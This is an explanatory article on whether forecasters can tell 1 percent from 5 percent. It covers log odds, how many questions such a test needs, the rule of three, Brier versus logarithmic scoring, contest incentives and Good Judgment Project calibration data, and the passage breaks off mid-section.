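# Very small and very large probabilities: can forecasters tell 1 percent from 5 percent?

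## What it means to tell 1 percent from 5 percent

A probability forecast is someone's estimate, between 0 and 100 percent, of how likely an event is. Weather services issue these forecasts for rain, doctors give them for a patient's survival, and large tournaments have collected them for wars, elections and epidemics since 2011. Once the outcomes of enough events are known, anyone can compare them with the forecasts.

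The comparison gets harder in the tails, below about 10 percent and above about 90 percent. A forecaster who says 1 percent and one who says 5 percent both expect the event not to happen, and both will nearly always be right about that. Yet they disagree by a factor of five about how often such events occur. Anyone who has to act on such a number has reason to care how much evidence it takes to show which estimate is right, and whether people can make so fine a distinction at all.

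### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 5 percent chance, about 5 in 100 of them happen. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give the same definition, using forecasts of about 80 percent as their example. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Many papers call calibration "reliability" and use "resolution" for a measure closely related to discrimination. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe calibration as appropriate humility and resolution as appropriate decisiveness.

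A forecaster can have one without the other. Suppose four people answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 30 of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Questions | Events that happen | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Ana | 5% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Ben | 3% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Cora | 5% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Cora | 25% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Dev | 1% | 500 | 15 | 3% |
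| Dev | 5% | 500 | 15 | 3% |

Ana has both properties. Ben always forecasts the base rate, the share of such events that happen, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Cora sorts the questions as well as Ana does, but all her forecasts are five times too high. Dev also uses 1 and 5 percent, and his average forecast of 3 percent matches the overall frequency, so he would pass a careless check. But events happen equally often whether he says 1 percent or 5 percent.

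Cora's fault is much easier to repair than Ben's or Dev's. Someone who knows her record can divide her forecasts by five and get Ana's. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the ROC curve, a standard graph of discrimination, stays the same under any change to the forecasts that keeps their order. No arithmetic will turn Ben's or Dev's numbers into Ana's, because their forecasts lack the information.

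The same paper compares four real services that forecast the chance of a solar flare the next day, using forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration did best on both properties. Flares came less often than the forecasts from the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin implied. The Korean Space Weather Agency was the worst at telling flare days from quiet ones.

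### Odds, log odds and the mirror between 0 and 100

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 1 percent is therefore odds of 1 to 99, and 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, which are about 5.2 times as high. The odds at 49 percent are only 1.2 times the odds at 45 percent, although that gap is also four percentage points.

Log odds, here the natural logarithm of the odds, turn these ratios into distances. The log odds are −4.60 at 1 percent, −2.94 at 5 percent and 0 at 50 percent. The distance from 5 to 1 percent is 1.65, about ten times the distance from 49 to 45 percent. Moving the same distance up from 50 percent leads to 84 percent.

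Comparing odds makes sense because, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a fixed factor. That factor is how much likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Moving from 1 to 5 percent takes evidence with a factor of about 5.2, and the same evidence would move an undecided person from 50 to 84 percent. People who round 1 percent up to 5 because both "are small" are making a change that they would probably want to justify in the middle of the scale.

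The log-odds scale also has no lower limit. One in a thousand is −6.91, farther from 1 percent than 1 percent is from 5, and a probability of zero is infinitely far away. In the solar flare comparison, the Korean agency at least once gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, one such error was enough to make the agency's average score infinitely bad.

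On a yes-or-no question, a very small probability of one answer is also a very large probability of the other. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave him a 1 percent chance of losing it also gave him a 99 percent chance of keeping it. These are the same forecast, and their log odds differ only in sign (−4.60 and +4.60). So a person who feels comfortable with "99 percent sure" and uneasy about "a 1 percent chance" is reacting to the wording.

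Researchers often use this symmetry to pool their data. Mellers and colleagues (2014) sorted each forecast on a two-way question by the probability of the outcome the forecaster thought more likely, so their calibration graphs run only from 50 to 100 percent. Forecasts of "1 percent yes" and "99 percent yes" both appear at 99 percent. This combines the scarce data from the two tails, but if forecasters handle unlikely changes well and near-certain changes badly, the combined graph cannot show the difference.

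### When four percentage points change a decision

In 1998, the economist Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithmic score because its users must accept that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously" (quoted in Dimitriadis et al., 2023). He found that value judgment unacceptable.

Whether he was right depends on the decision, and the same paper provides a way to work out how. Someone deciding on a precaution can make two errors: a false alarm, which wastes the cost of the precaution, and a missed event. The precaution is worth taking when the odds of the event exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose that closing a port for a storm that never comes costs 3 million dollars, and that staying open through a storm that does come costs 100 million more than closing would have. The ratio is 3 to 100, which corresponds to a probability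 of about 2.9 percent. At 1 percent, staying open costs 1 million on average and closing costs almost 3 million, so the harbour master should keep the port open. At 5 percent, staying open costs 5 million and closing still costs a little under 3 million, so the harbour master should close it.

The port should stay open on either forecast if a needless closure cost 10 million, and close on either if it cost half a million. The gap between 1 and 5 percent changes the decision only when the cost ratio falls between 1 to 99 and 1 to 19. Cheap precautions against large losses often fall in that range. Selten's complaint seems fair for a forecast that nobody will act on, or one where the threshold for action lies outside 1 to 5 percent, but much less fair for flood defences, insurance or war.

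Repetition also widens the gap. If the years are independent, a risk of 1 percent a year becomes 18 percent over twenty years, and a risk of 5 percent a year becomes 64 percent, so a small probability means little without a stated period. Bridget Williams and the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament report that teams most often put the historical rate of a disease killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year. Several teams noted that this rate, carried forward, gives a chance of roughly 20 to 24 percent by 2100.

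### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether a forecaster "can do" small probabilities may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ.

*Are forecasts of 1 percent right on average?* This is a question about calibration at one point of the scale. To check it, one collects every event to which a forecaster gave 1 percent and counts how many happened. Mellers and colleagues recall in their 2019 chapter that many people doubt that a unique event, such as a war with North Korea, can have a probability, while others reply that every event is unique in some respect and that everything depends on the class one puts it in. Calibration partly avoids this dispute because it measures how often a person's 1 percent forecasts come true, and those can cover events as different as a Russian inauguration, an oil price and a naval clash. But the count cannot show that the next forecast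 belongs with the earlier ones. A record built on elections and oil prices is little evidence of how well the forecaster will judge a kind of event they have never faced.

*Do events given 5 percent happen more often than events given 1 percent?* This is discrimination within the tail. Dev fails this test, and Cora would pass it despite having all the numbers wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, examined 86 forecasts of next-day rain at Niamey, in Niger, from the European weather centre's ensemble, a set of 52 parallel simulations. Their method merges neighbouring forecast values wherever the observed frequency fails to rise from one to the next. It merged everything between about 17 and 38 percent into a single group, in which rain fell 12.5 percent of the time. In that record, a forecast of 38 percent did not indicate a higher chance of rain than a forecast of 17 percent.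 With only 86 forecasts, the record may be too small to reveal a real difference, and this problem grows as the events get rarer. A forecaster's tail resolution can be defined as the smallest difference between two extreme probabilities that the forecaster's record shows to be meaningful. If a forecaster's 1 percent and 5 percent events happen at visibly different rates, that resolution is at least fine enough to tell 1 percent from 5 percent.

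One outcome is hardly ever enough to judge a forecast. It can refute a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, but for anything in between it provides only some evidence. Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent, another says 5 percent, and an observer has no idea which to trust. If the event happens, the evidence favours the higher forecast by five to one, and the observer should raise the probability that its forecaster is the better guide from 50 to 83 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the lower forecast by only 99 to 95, and the probability that its forecaster is the better guide rises from 50 to 51 percent. Because the event usually won't happen, most single outcomes provide almost no evidence, so a fair test needs hundreds of them.

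When an unlikely event does happen, it can also make a better forecasting method look worse. In September 2011 a tournament asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20 percent, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone, although the teams were clearly better over the whole tournament.

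### Two tournaments

That question came from the Good Judgment Project, the best-known source of evidence on human forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete in forecasting world events. The project, run by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, won every year. Thousands of volunteers gave it more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, and IARPA (2017) later released the data to other researchers. The contest rewarded movement toward the tails. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that the winners were those who moved probabilities fastest toward 0 for events that did not happen and toward 1 for events that did, without incurring large penalties for mistakes.

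At the end of each year, the project took its top 2 percent of forecasters, called them superforecasters and had them work together. The first 60 worked in five teams of twelve. They earned their reputation on fairly short-term forecasts, since questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, asked about much longer time spans. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters came from the original project or had excelled in later tournaments of the same kind. The institute found the experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they do not represent their fields as a whole. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others, but few changed their minds.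 *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert on the risks in question ended with a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, and the median superforecaster with 1 percent.

This is nearly the same as disagreeing over 1 and 5 percent, on a question where nobody can collect hundreds of outcomes. Williams calls it an open question whether skill on short-run questions carries over to such long-run ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's journal article, acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' number over the experts', by a ratio of 99 to 94.

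## Setting up a test of small probabilities

To test whether events a forecaster puts at 1 percent and at 5 percent happen at different rates, a tester collects the questions that got each forecast, waits for the outcomes and counts how many events in each group happened. The main difficulty is getting enough questions.

### How many questions it takes

A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1−p), which is 0.0099 if the true rate is 1 percent and 0.0475 if it is 5 percent. The frequency in a group of n independent questions has that variance divided by n, and the variance of the difference between the two groups' frequencies is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of its typical random error, is therefore √(0.0574/n).

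By convention, a difference counts as real if chance alone would produce one that large, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. But if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap (80 percent power), the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors wider, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.04 = 2.80 × √(0.0574/n) gives n = 7.85 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or about 280 questions in each group.

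The figure of 280 questions per group is slightly optimistic. The tester expects about 3 events in the 1 percent group and 14 in the 5 percent group, and the bell curve behind the formula fits such small counts poorly. A standard correction raises the number to about 330 per group. Even without the correction, the test needs 560 questions in total, about as many as the Good Judgment Project asked in four years across the whole range of probabilities.

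The same formula gives the numbers for other pairs.

| True rates to separate | Questions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 45% and 49% | 2,440 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 2,900 |

A gap of four percentage points is much easier to detect near zero than in the middle of the scale, because outcomes vary less there. But gaps in the tail are usually smaller than four points. Dividing both probabilities by ten, from 1 and 5 percent to 0.1 and 0.5 percent, makes the test about ten times as long.

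Two forecasters who answer the same questions can settle a narrower dispute sooner. Suppose one always forecasts 1 percent and the other always forecasts 5 percent. A single non-event barely favours either forecaster, but the evidence accumulates over many questions. If the true rate is 1 percent, the evidence favours the lower forecast by 20 to 1 after about 120 questions on average. If the true rate is 5 percent, it favours the higher forecast by the same ratio after about 75. This test shows which forecast is closer to the overall rate, but not whether either forecaster can pick out the likelier events.

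Earthquake forecasters face a much harder version of the problem. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared two models over 10,000 cells of space and time. One gives each cell a 0.1 percent chance of an earthquake, and the other gives it a third of that. They chose 0.1 percent because it is comparable to an estimate for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake. The models predict about 10 and 3 active cells, meaning cells with an earthquake. With 95 percent confidence intervals, the data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells are active and the lower one only if fewer than 2 are. So even if the higher forecast is exactly right, there is a 79 percent chance that 10,000 outcomes won't show which forecast is better.

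### When nothing happens

A test of small probabilities will often produce no events. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent questions is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no events. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no deaths or complications. Zero deaths among 100 patients is compatible with a death rate of up to 3 percent. For forecasts, 60 questions without an event support a probability below 5 percent, 300 support one below 1 percent, and 3,000 support one below 0.1 percent.

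A forecaster who is right can easily fail such a test. If events happen 0.5 percent of the time, someone who says "below 1 percent" is right, but has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 questions without an event. One event raises the number of questions needed to pass to about 470. If a forecaster's 1 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated, 300 of them should produce about three events, so seeing none would suggest that the forecasts were too high.

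A test with no failures can be strong evidence for telling one pair of failure rates apart and nearly worthless for another pair. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for safety tests in which an AI model gets 520 prompts asking for something harmful and never complies. That result favours a failure rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by almost 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by only 1.3 to 1.

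### Many forecasts, few outcomes

All these figures count independent outcomes, and a forecasting record usually has far fewer of those than forecasts. The Good Judgment Project collected roughly a million forecasts on only about 500 events. If a thousand people give a coup a 1 percent chance and it happens, the tester has a thousand forecasts that look bad but only one event. One person who repeats a forecast every day for three months also supplies many forecasts on one event. Extra forecasts help in comparing people or averaging their views, but they add almost nothing to an estimate of how often events given a 1 percent chance happen. A tester can guard against this by using one forecast per person per question, the one standing on a day fixed in advance, and still treating everyone's forecasts on that question as sharing a single outcome.

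Related questions cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a forecaster rightly gives 1 percent to each of 300 questions, which fall into 30 sets of ten. Each set depends on a single cause, such as a banking crisis, so either all ten of its events happen or none do. If the questions were independent, the chance of seeing no events would be 5 percent. With these sets it is 74 percent, and the rest of the time at least ten events happen. A good forecaster's probabilities would therefore look too high in most years and much too low in the others. A record with no events would amount to 30 independent outcomes, so by the rule of three it would support only the claim that the probability is below 10 percent.

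Most sets of questions are less tightly linked than this. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of questions by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number in each set and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a set. With sets of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 300 questions provide about as much information as 81 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured a similar effect in tests of language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, so many questions share a passage. When Miller allowed for that, the standard error of a model's score was three times as large as the usual formula implied, which means the 9,622 questions are about as informative as roughly 1,000 independent ones. That test scores answers as right or wrong, and its factor of three is not a reliable guide for geopolitics, where the links between questions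 are harder to see.

Forecasting studies often assume that questions are independent. *ForecastBench* (2024), which describes a benchmark for comparing AI forecasters, does so in its statistical tests. It acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the differences between models, but offers the variety of its questions as some reassurance. That seems reasonable for comparing average scores, but it is less reassuring for counting rare events, because one shared cause could produce most of the events in the sample. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

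Two forecasters who answer the same questions find many of the same ones hard, so their scores are correlated. This correlation helps when comparing them, because the difference between their scores varies less than the scores themselves. Both Miller and *ForecastBench* therefore compare forecasters question by question.

### What each score charges for an error

Few forecasters use only 1 and 5 percent, so tournaments usually score every forecast and average the results. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives a convenient formula for what to expect. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

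p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid, so even a perfect forecaster should not expect a score of zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) corrects the common belief that they should. The second term is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. When the true probability is 1 percent, a forecast of 5 percent adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the expected score. A forecast of 54 percent adds the same amount when the true probability is 50 percent.

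The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Its expected cost for saying q when the truth is p is

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

| True probability | Stated | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
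| 10% | 25% | 0.0225 | 0.072 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 90% | 50% | 0.1600 | 0.368 |

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 5 percent when the true probability is 1 percent about eight times as heavily as a forecast of 54 percent when it is 50 percent. The table also shows how little errors in the tail affect an average Brier score. A forecaster who says 5 percent instead of 1 percent on a hundred questions loses 0.16 points in total, the same as for saying 50 percent on a single question where the true probability is 90 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the total penalty for the hundred small errors is almost seven times the penalty for the one large error.

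Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. But the two scores can rank wrong forecasts differently. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of 0 and 25 percent for an event with a true probability of 10 percent. The forecast of 0 gets the better expected Brier score, even though an event forecast as impossible then happens one time in ten. Jewson thinks this is clearly wrong and that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score, but admits that the argument rests on intuition. Reinhard Selten had the opposite intuition, that small differences between small probabilities don't deserve so much weight.

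The logarithmic score is a better choice than the Brier score for testing whether someone can tell 1 percent from 5. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an earthquake alarm, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for anyone who cares about telling very low from extremely low probabilities, and Metaculus chose it because it is more sensitive below 10 and above 90 percent.

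But a more sensitive score doesn't add evidence. If one forecaster always says 1 percent and another always says 5 percent, their Brier and logarithmic scores depend only on how many events happened. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score if the frequency is above 3 percent, and the better logarithmic score if it is above 2.5 percent. A few surprises can also dominate the average logarithmic score, so a tester should report it separately for the tail, along with the number of events that happened there.

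### When someone says zero

If a forecaster says 0 percent and the event happens, the Brier score for that question is 1, the worst possible. A forecast of 1 percent would have scored 0.98, so calling the event impossible scores only slightly worse than calling it unlikely. The logarithmic score for the 0 percent forecast is minus infinity, which ruined the Korean agency's average in the solar flare comparison.

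Some statisticians object to how heavily the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of zero when the event happens. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) answers them with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a run of outcomes. After n trials without an event, the rule puts the chance of an event on the next trial at 1/(n+2), which is small but never zero. On this view, a forecast of zero for a possible event is a real mistake, and the score should penalize it.

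In practice, people who enter 0 often mean "very small". Good Judgment Open, the project's public successor, and its sister platforms accept only whole percentages, so someone who believes 0.3 percent has to enter either 0 or 1. Analysts who want a finite average score therefore replace every 0 with some small number, which is called "clipping". Metaculus limits forecasts in advance to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

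The choice of that number can decide who wins. Suppose Zoe says 0 percent on 200 questions, one rival says 1 percent on every question, and another says 5 percent. One of the 200 events then happens.

| Forecaster | Average logarithmic loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Rival who said 1% | 0.033 |
| Rival who said 5% | 0.066 |
| Zoe, zeros replaced with 1% | 0.033 |
| Zoe, zeros replaced with 0.1% | 0.036 |
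| Zoe, zeros replaced with 0.01% | 0.046 |
| Zoe, zeros replaced with 0.0001% | 0.069 |

Zoe ties for first place if the analyst replaces zeros with 1 percent and comes last if the analyst replaces them with one in a million, and the analyst can't tell from Zoe's forecasts which replacement is fair.

Clipping at 1 percent also erases every distinction below 1 percent, so an analyst can't use the clipped data to test whether the forecaster could make them. A limit built into the platform can make forecasters look biased when they aren't. People who believe 0.01 percent but can't enter less than 0.1 percent will seem to overpredict rare events by a factor of ten, even if their judgment is good. An analyst can avoid the worst of these problems by choosing the replacement value before seeing the outcomes, repeating the analysis with several other values, and reporting separately how many forecasts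 were zero and how many of those events happened.

### Contests reward the wrong numbers

Under a proper score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but many want to win, which can require a dishonest forecast. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two contestants. The first believes an event has an 80 percent chance, and the second believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of winning. Saying 95 percent instead raises that to 80 percent, because she then wins if the event happens. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed more generally that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically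 exaggerate toward 0 or 1.

The temptation to exaggerate is especially strong with very small probabilities. Suppose every contestant believes that each of twenty independent events has a 3 percent chance of happening. A contestant who enters 0 for all of them beats those who enter 3 percent if none of the events happens, and there is a 54 percent chance of that if the 3 percent is right. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if any of the events does happen, but this is no deterrent when only first place wins a prize.

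This happens in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled the games and then what the other contestants would submit, and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Asking more questions somewhat reduces the incentive to distort forecasts in a contest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and faced 30 opponents on five questions about quantities. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3 percent of the time when distorting two of them. After about ten questions, the gain from distorting one forecast was much smaller. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and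 Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that a contestant who knows far more than the others gains by moving toward their forecasts to protect the lead, however many events there are. Weaker contestants may still gamble on extreme forecasts.

Even when everyone is honest, the winner may just be lucky. Aldous simulated 300 contestants on 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, while some of the many others scored better because they happened to err in the right direction. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made moderate errors. The simulation also assumed that contestants err independently, but people who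 read the same news make correlated errors.

Some scoring rules reward forecasters for overstating small probabilities instead. Good Judgment Open, as Sempere and Lawsen describe it, averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. If the event happened in the first week, the question closed and that week's forecasts made up the whole average, but if it never happened, they counted for only a small part. Contestants could therefore expect better scores if their early forecasts were higher than the probability they believed. In the paper's example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening exactly two weeks in, and otherwise the question runs for a year, which makes the best opening forecast 74 percent.

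Their formula also covers an event with a 1 percent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. The paper prints 99.86 percent as the best entry, but that figure comes from using a probability of 1 instead of 0.01. The correct answer is about 88 percent, which is still far above the true chance of 1 percent. Metaculus avoids the problem by averaging over the full scheduled period even when a question closes early.

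Anyone who tests a record for overprediction needs to know what the forecasters were trying to win. Witkowski and colleagues propose a better way to award a prize. Each question has a lottery in which a better score brings a better chance of winning, and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. Contestants then do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided that learning about one event wouldn't change their beliefs about the others. Paying people according to their scores, with no bonus for rank, would be simpler.

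### A bin from 0 to 10 percent

Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot the average forecast in each bin against how often the events in that bin occurred. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration.

With ten equal bins, every forecast from 0 to 10 percent goes into a single point. Ana, Ben and Dev, the invented forecasters from the opening example, each answered 1,000 questions in that range. For each of them, the forecasts averaged 3 percent and 30 of the events happened. All three get the same point on the diagonal, even though Ana could tell 1 percent events from 5 percent events, Ben never tried, and Dev tried and failed. If the analyst plots the point at the middle of the bin, 5 percent, all three will appear to overpredict, though on average none of them does.

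Bins of equal width work poorly in the tails because they treat equal differences in percentage points as equally important. In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, niplav (2023) points out that bins of 5 points make 96 percent and 99.99999 percent as similar as 51 and 54.99999. niplav proposes adding random noise to the forecasts in log odds and measuring how much it takes to worsen the score noticeably. This directly estimates how finely a forecaster distinguishes probabilities, but the definition of "noticeably" is arbitrary, and the result describes the tails only if the analyst excludes forecasts from the rest of the scale.

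A reliability diagram can also use log odds, a scale on which 1 and 5 percent are far enough apart for each to have its own point. The analyst should set the group boundaries before seeing the outcomes, for example at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 percent, and give every point an error bar. The usual formula for error bars is unreliable for rare events, so Serafini and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probability of each possible count.

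For Ana, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3 percent at a forecast of 1 percent, and from 3.3 to 7.3 percent at a forecast of 5 percent. The intervals don't overlap, and each contains her forecast. Dev's interval is 1.7 to 4.9 percent at both forecasts, which excludes both 1 and 5, so the diagram shows that his 1 percent forecasts were too low and his 5 percent forecasts were too high.

The phrase "tail calibration" has another meaning in statistics. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study forecasts of quantities such as rainfall, where the forecaster gives a probability for every possible amount. They test whether the forecast gets the chance of exceeding a very high threshold right, and how far above it the rain goes. Their tail consists of extreme amounts of rain rather than extreme probabilities, so it includes a record downpour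 even when the forecast chance of one is 60 percent.

A group with no events can't be plotted as a point on a log-odds diagram, because a frequency of zero lies infinitely far down. The analyst can still draw the upper end of its interval. For 50 questions without an event, the interval extends up to 7.1 percent, so it includes both 1 percent and 5 percent. The rule of three gives a slightly lower limit, 6 percent, because it puts all its 5 percent error on one side.

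## What tournament records show near 0 and 100 percent

The main tournament studies offer only indirect evidence, because none compares a few hundred events forecast at 1 percent with a few hundred forecast at 5 percent. They report how often people were wrong when they said they were certain, and whether their scores got worse when a researcher made their small probabilities less precise. Most of this evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, and the results for ordinary volunteers differ sharply from those for superforecasters.

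### Certain, and wrong one time in six

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. They left out the superforecasters of the second and third years, so the data come mainly from educated amateurs who followed the news. For each forecast, they took the outcome the person thought most likely, treated the probability the person gave it as their confidence, and checked how often that outcome happened.

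On average the volunteers were 65.4 percent confident and right 63.3 percent of the time. That overconfidence of 2.1 points is small compared with the roughly 9 points found in a review of earlier studies. But most forecasts were far from 0 or 100 percent, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy at the extremes. Volunteers were completely certain in 7.8 percent of the forecasts, or about 38,600. Those forecasts were right 84 percent of the time, less often than forecasts made with 95 percent confidence, which were right 90 percent of the time.

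Volunteers were wrong 10 percent of the time when they gave themselves a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and 16 percent of the time when they gave themselves no chance. This is worse than poor calibration alone, because the outcomes they ruled out happened more often than the ones they gave a 5 percent chance.

Results were similar in wider groups of forecasters, where forecasts made with more than 95 percent confidence were generally no more accurate than those made with 86 to 95 percent. On a yes-or-no question, that means outcomes given less than 5 percent happened about as often as outcomes given 5 to 14 percent. Moore and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy at the highest confidence levels to people who were completely certain, so volunteers who said 1 or 2 percent may have done better than those who said 0.

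Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average and for up to 549. A forecaster who says 0 percent with three months left has to predict that nothing will change in that time, but by the day before the deadline they can mostly rely on having seen no change so far.

Training and teamwork helped less at the ends of the scale than overall. Overall, untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained people in teams by only 0.7. But accuracy dropped for forecasts near 100 percent in all four combinations of training and teamwork, so the problem didn't depend on a lack of training. These four results aren't independent, because all the groups answered the same questions. The 38,600 forecasts made with certainty share at most 344 outcomes. A few big surprises could account for many of the roughly 6,200 that failed,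 so the figure of 84 percent is much less precise than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

### What IARPA left out

IARPA chose the tournament's questions and wanted them to be difficult. According to Moore and colleagues, it considered events with a chance below 10 percent or above 90 percent too easy. This makes sense in a contest, because a question that everybody gets right doesn't separate the teams. But it means the tournament tried to exclude events with probabilities near 0 or 100 percent.

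Screening like this can make a good forecaster look overconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 1,000 events. Of these, 900 have practically no chance and 100 have a 10 percent chance, but the forecaster can't tell which are which. About ten events happen, so the forecasts are right on average. Now suppose a screener recognizes the 900 near-impossible events and removes them before the contest. The forecaster still gives 1 percent to each of the other 100, but about ten of them happen, so the forecasts look ten times too low.

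A forecaster who knows about the screening should allow for it, and the volunteers could have noticed that few of their questions were hopeless. Even so, the 16 percent failure rate probably overstates how often people are wrong when they feel certain about an unscreened mix of events. It may be a better guide to how often they are wrong on the questions people bring to forecasters, since few would ask for a forecast of something they consider settled.

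The screening didn't prevent forecasts near 0 or 100 percent, because probabilities change while a question is open. An event that looked 30 percent likely in September may be only 2 percent likely in December if the deadline is near and nothing has happened. Many of the tournament's extreme forecasts must have come about this way, so they tested whether people could recognise that an open question was nearly settled. IARPA's questions provide little evidence about the different task of judging how often a pandemic or a great-power war occurs, with little to go on except history.

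Moore and colleagues find the volunteers' good calibration impressive because the questions were chosen for difficulty, and people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. This is a fair point about their average calibration, but it doesn't show how they would have handled events that everyone agreed were unlikely from the start.

### Rounding the small numbers away

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether forecasters' fine distinctions contain useful information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions over the project's four years. They divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. If the scores got worse, rounding had removed useful information. The researchers averaged the scores on each question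 before comparing them, so their sample was the 380 questions, not the individual forecasts.

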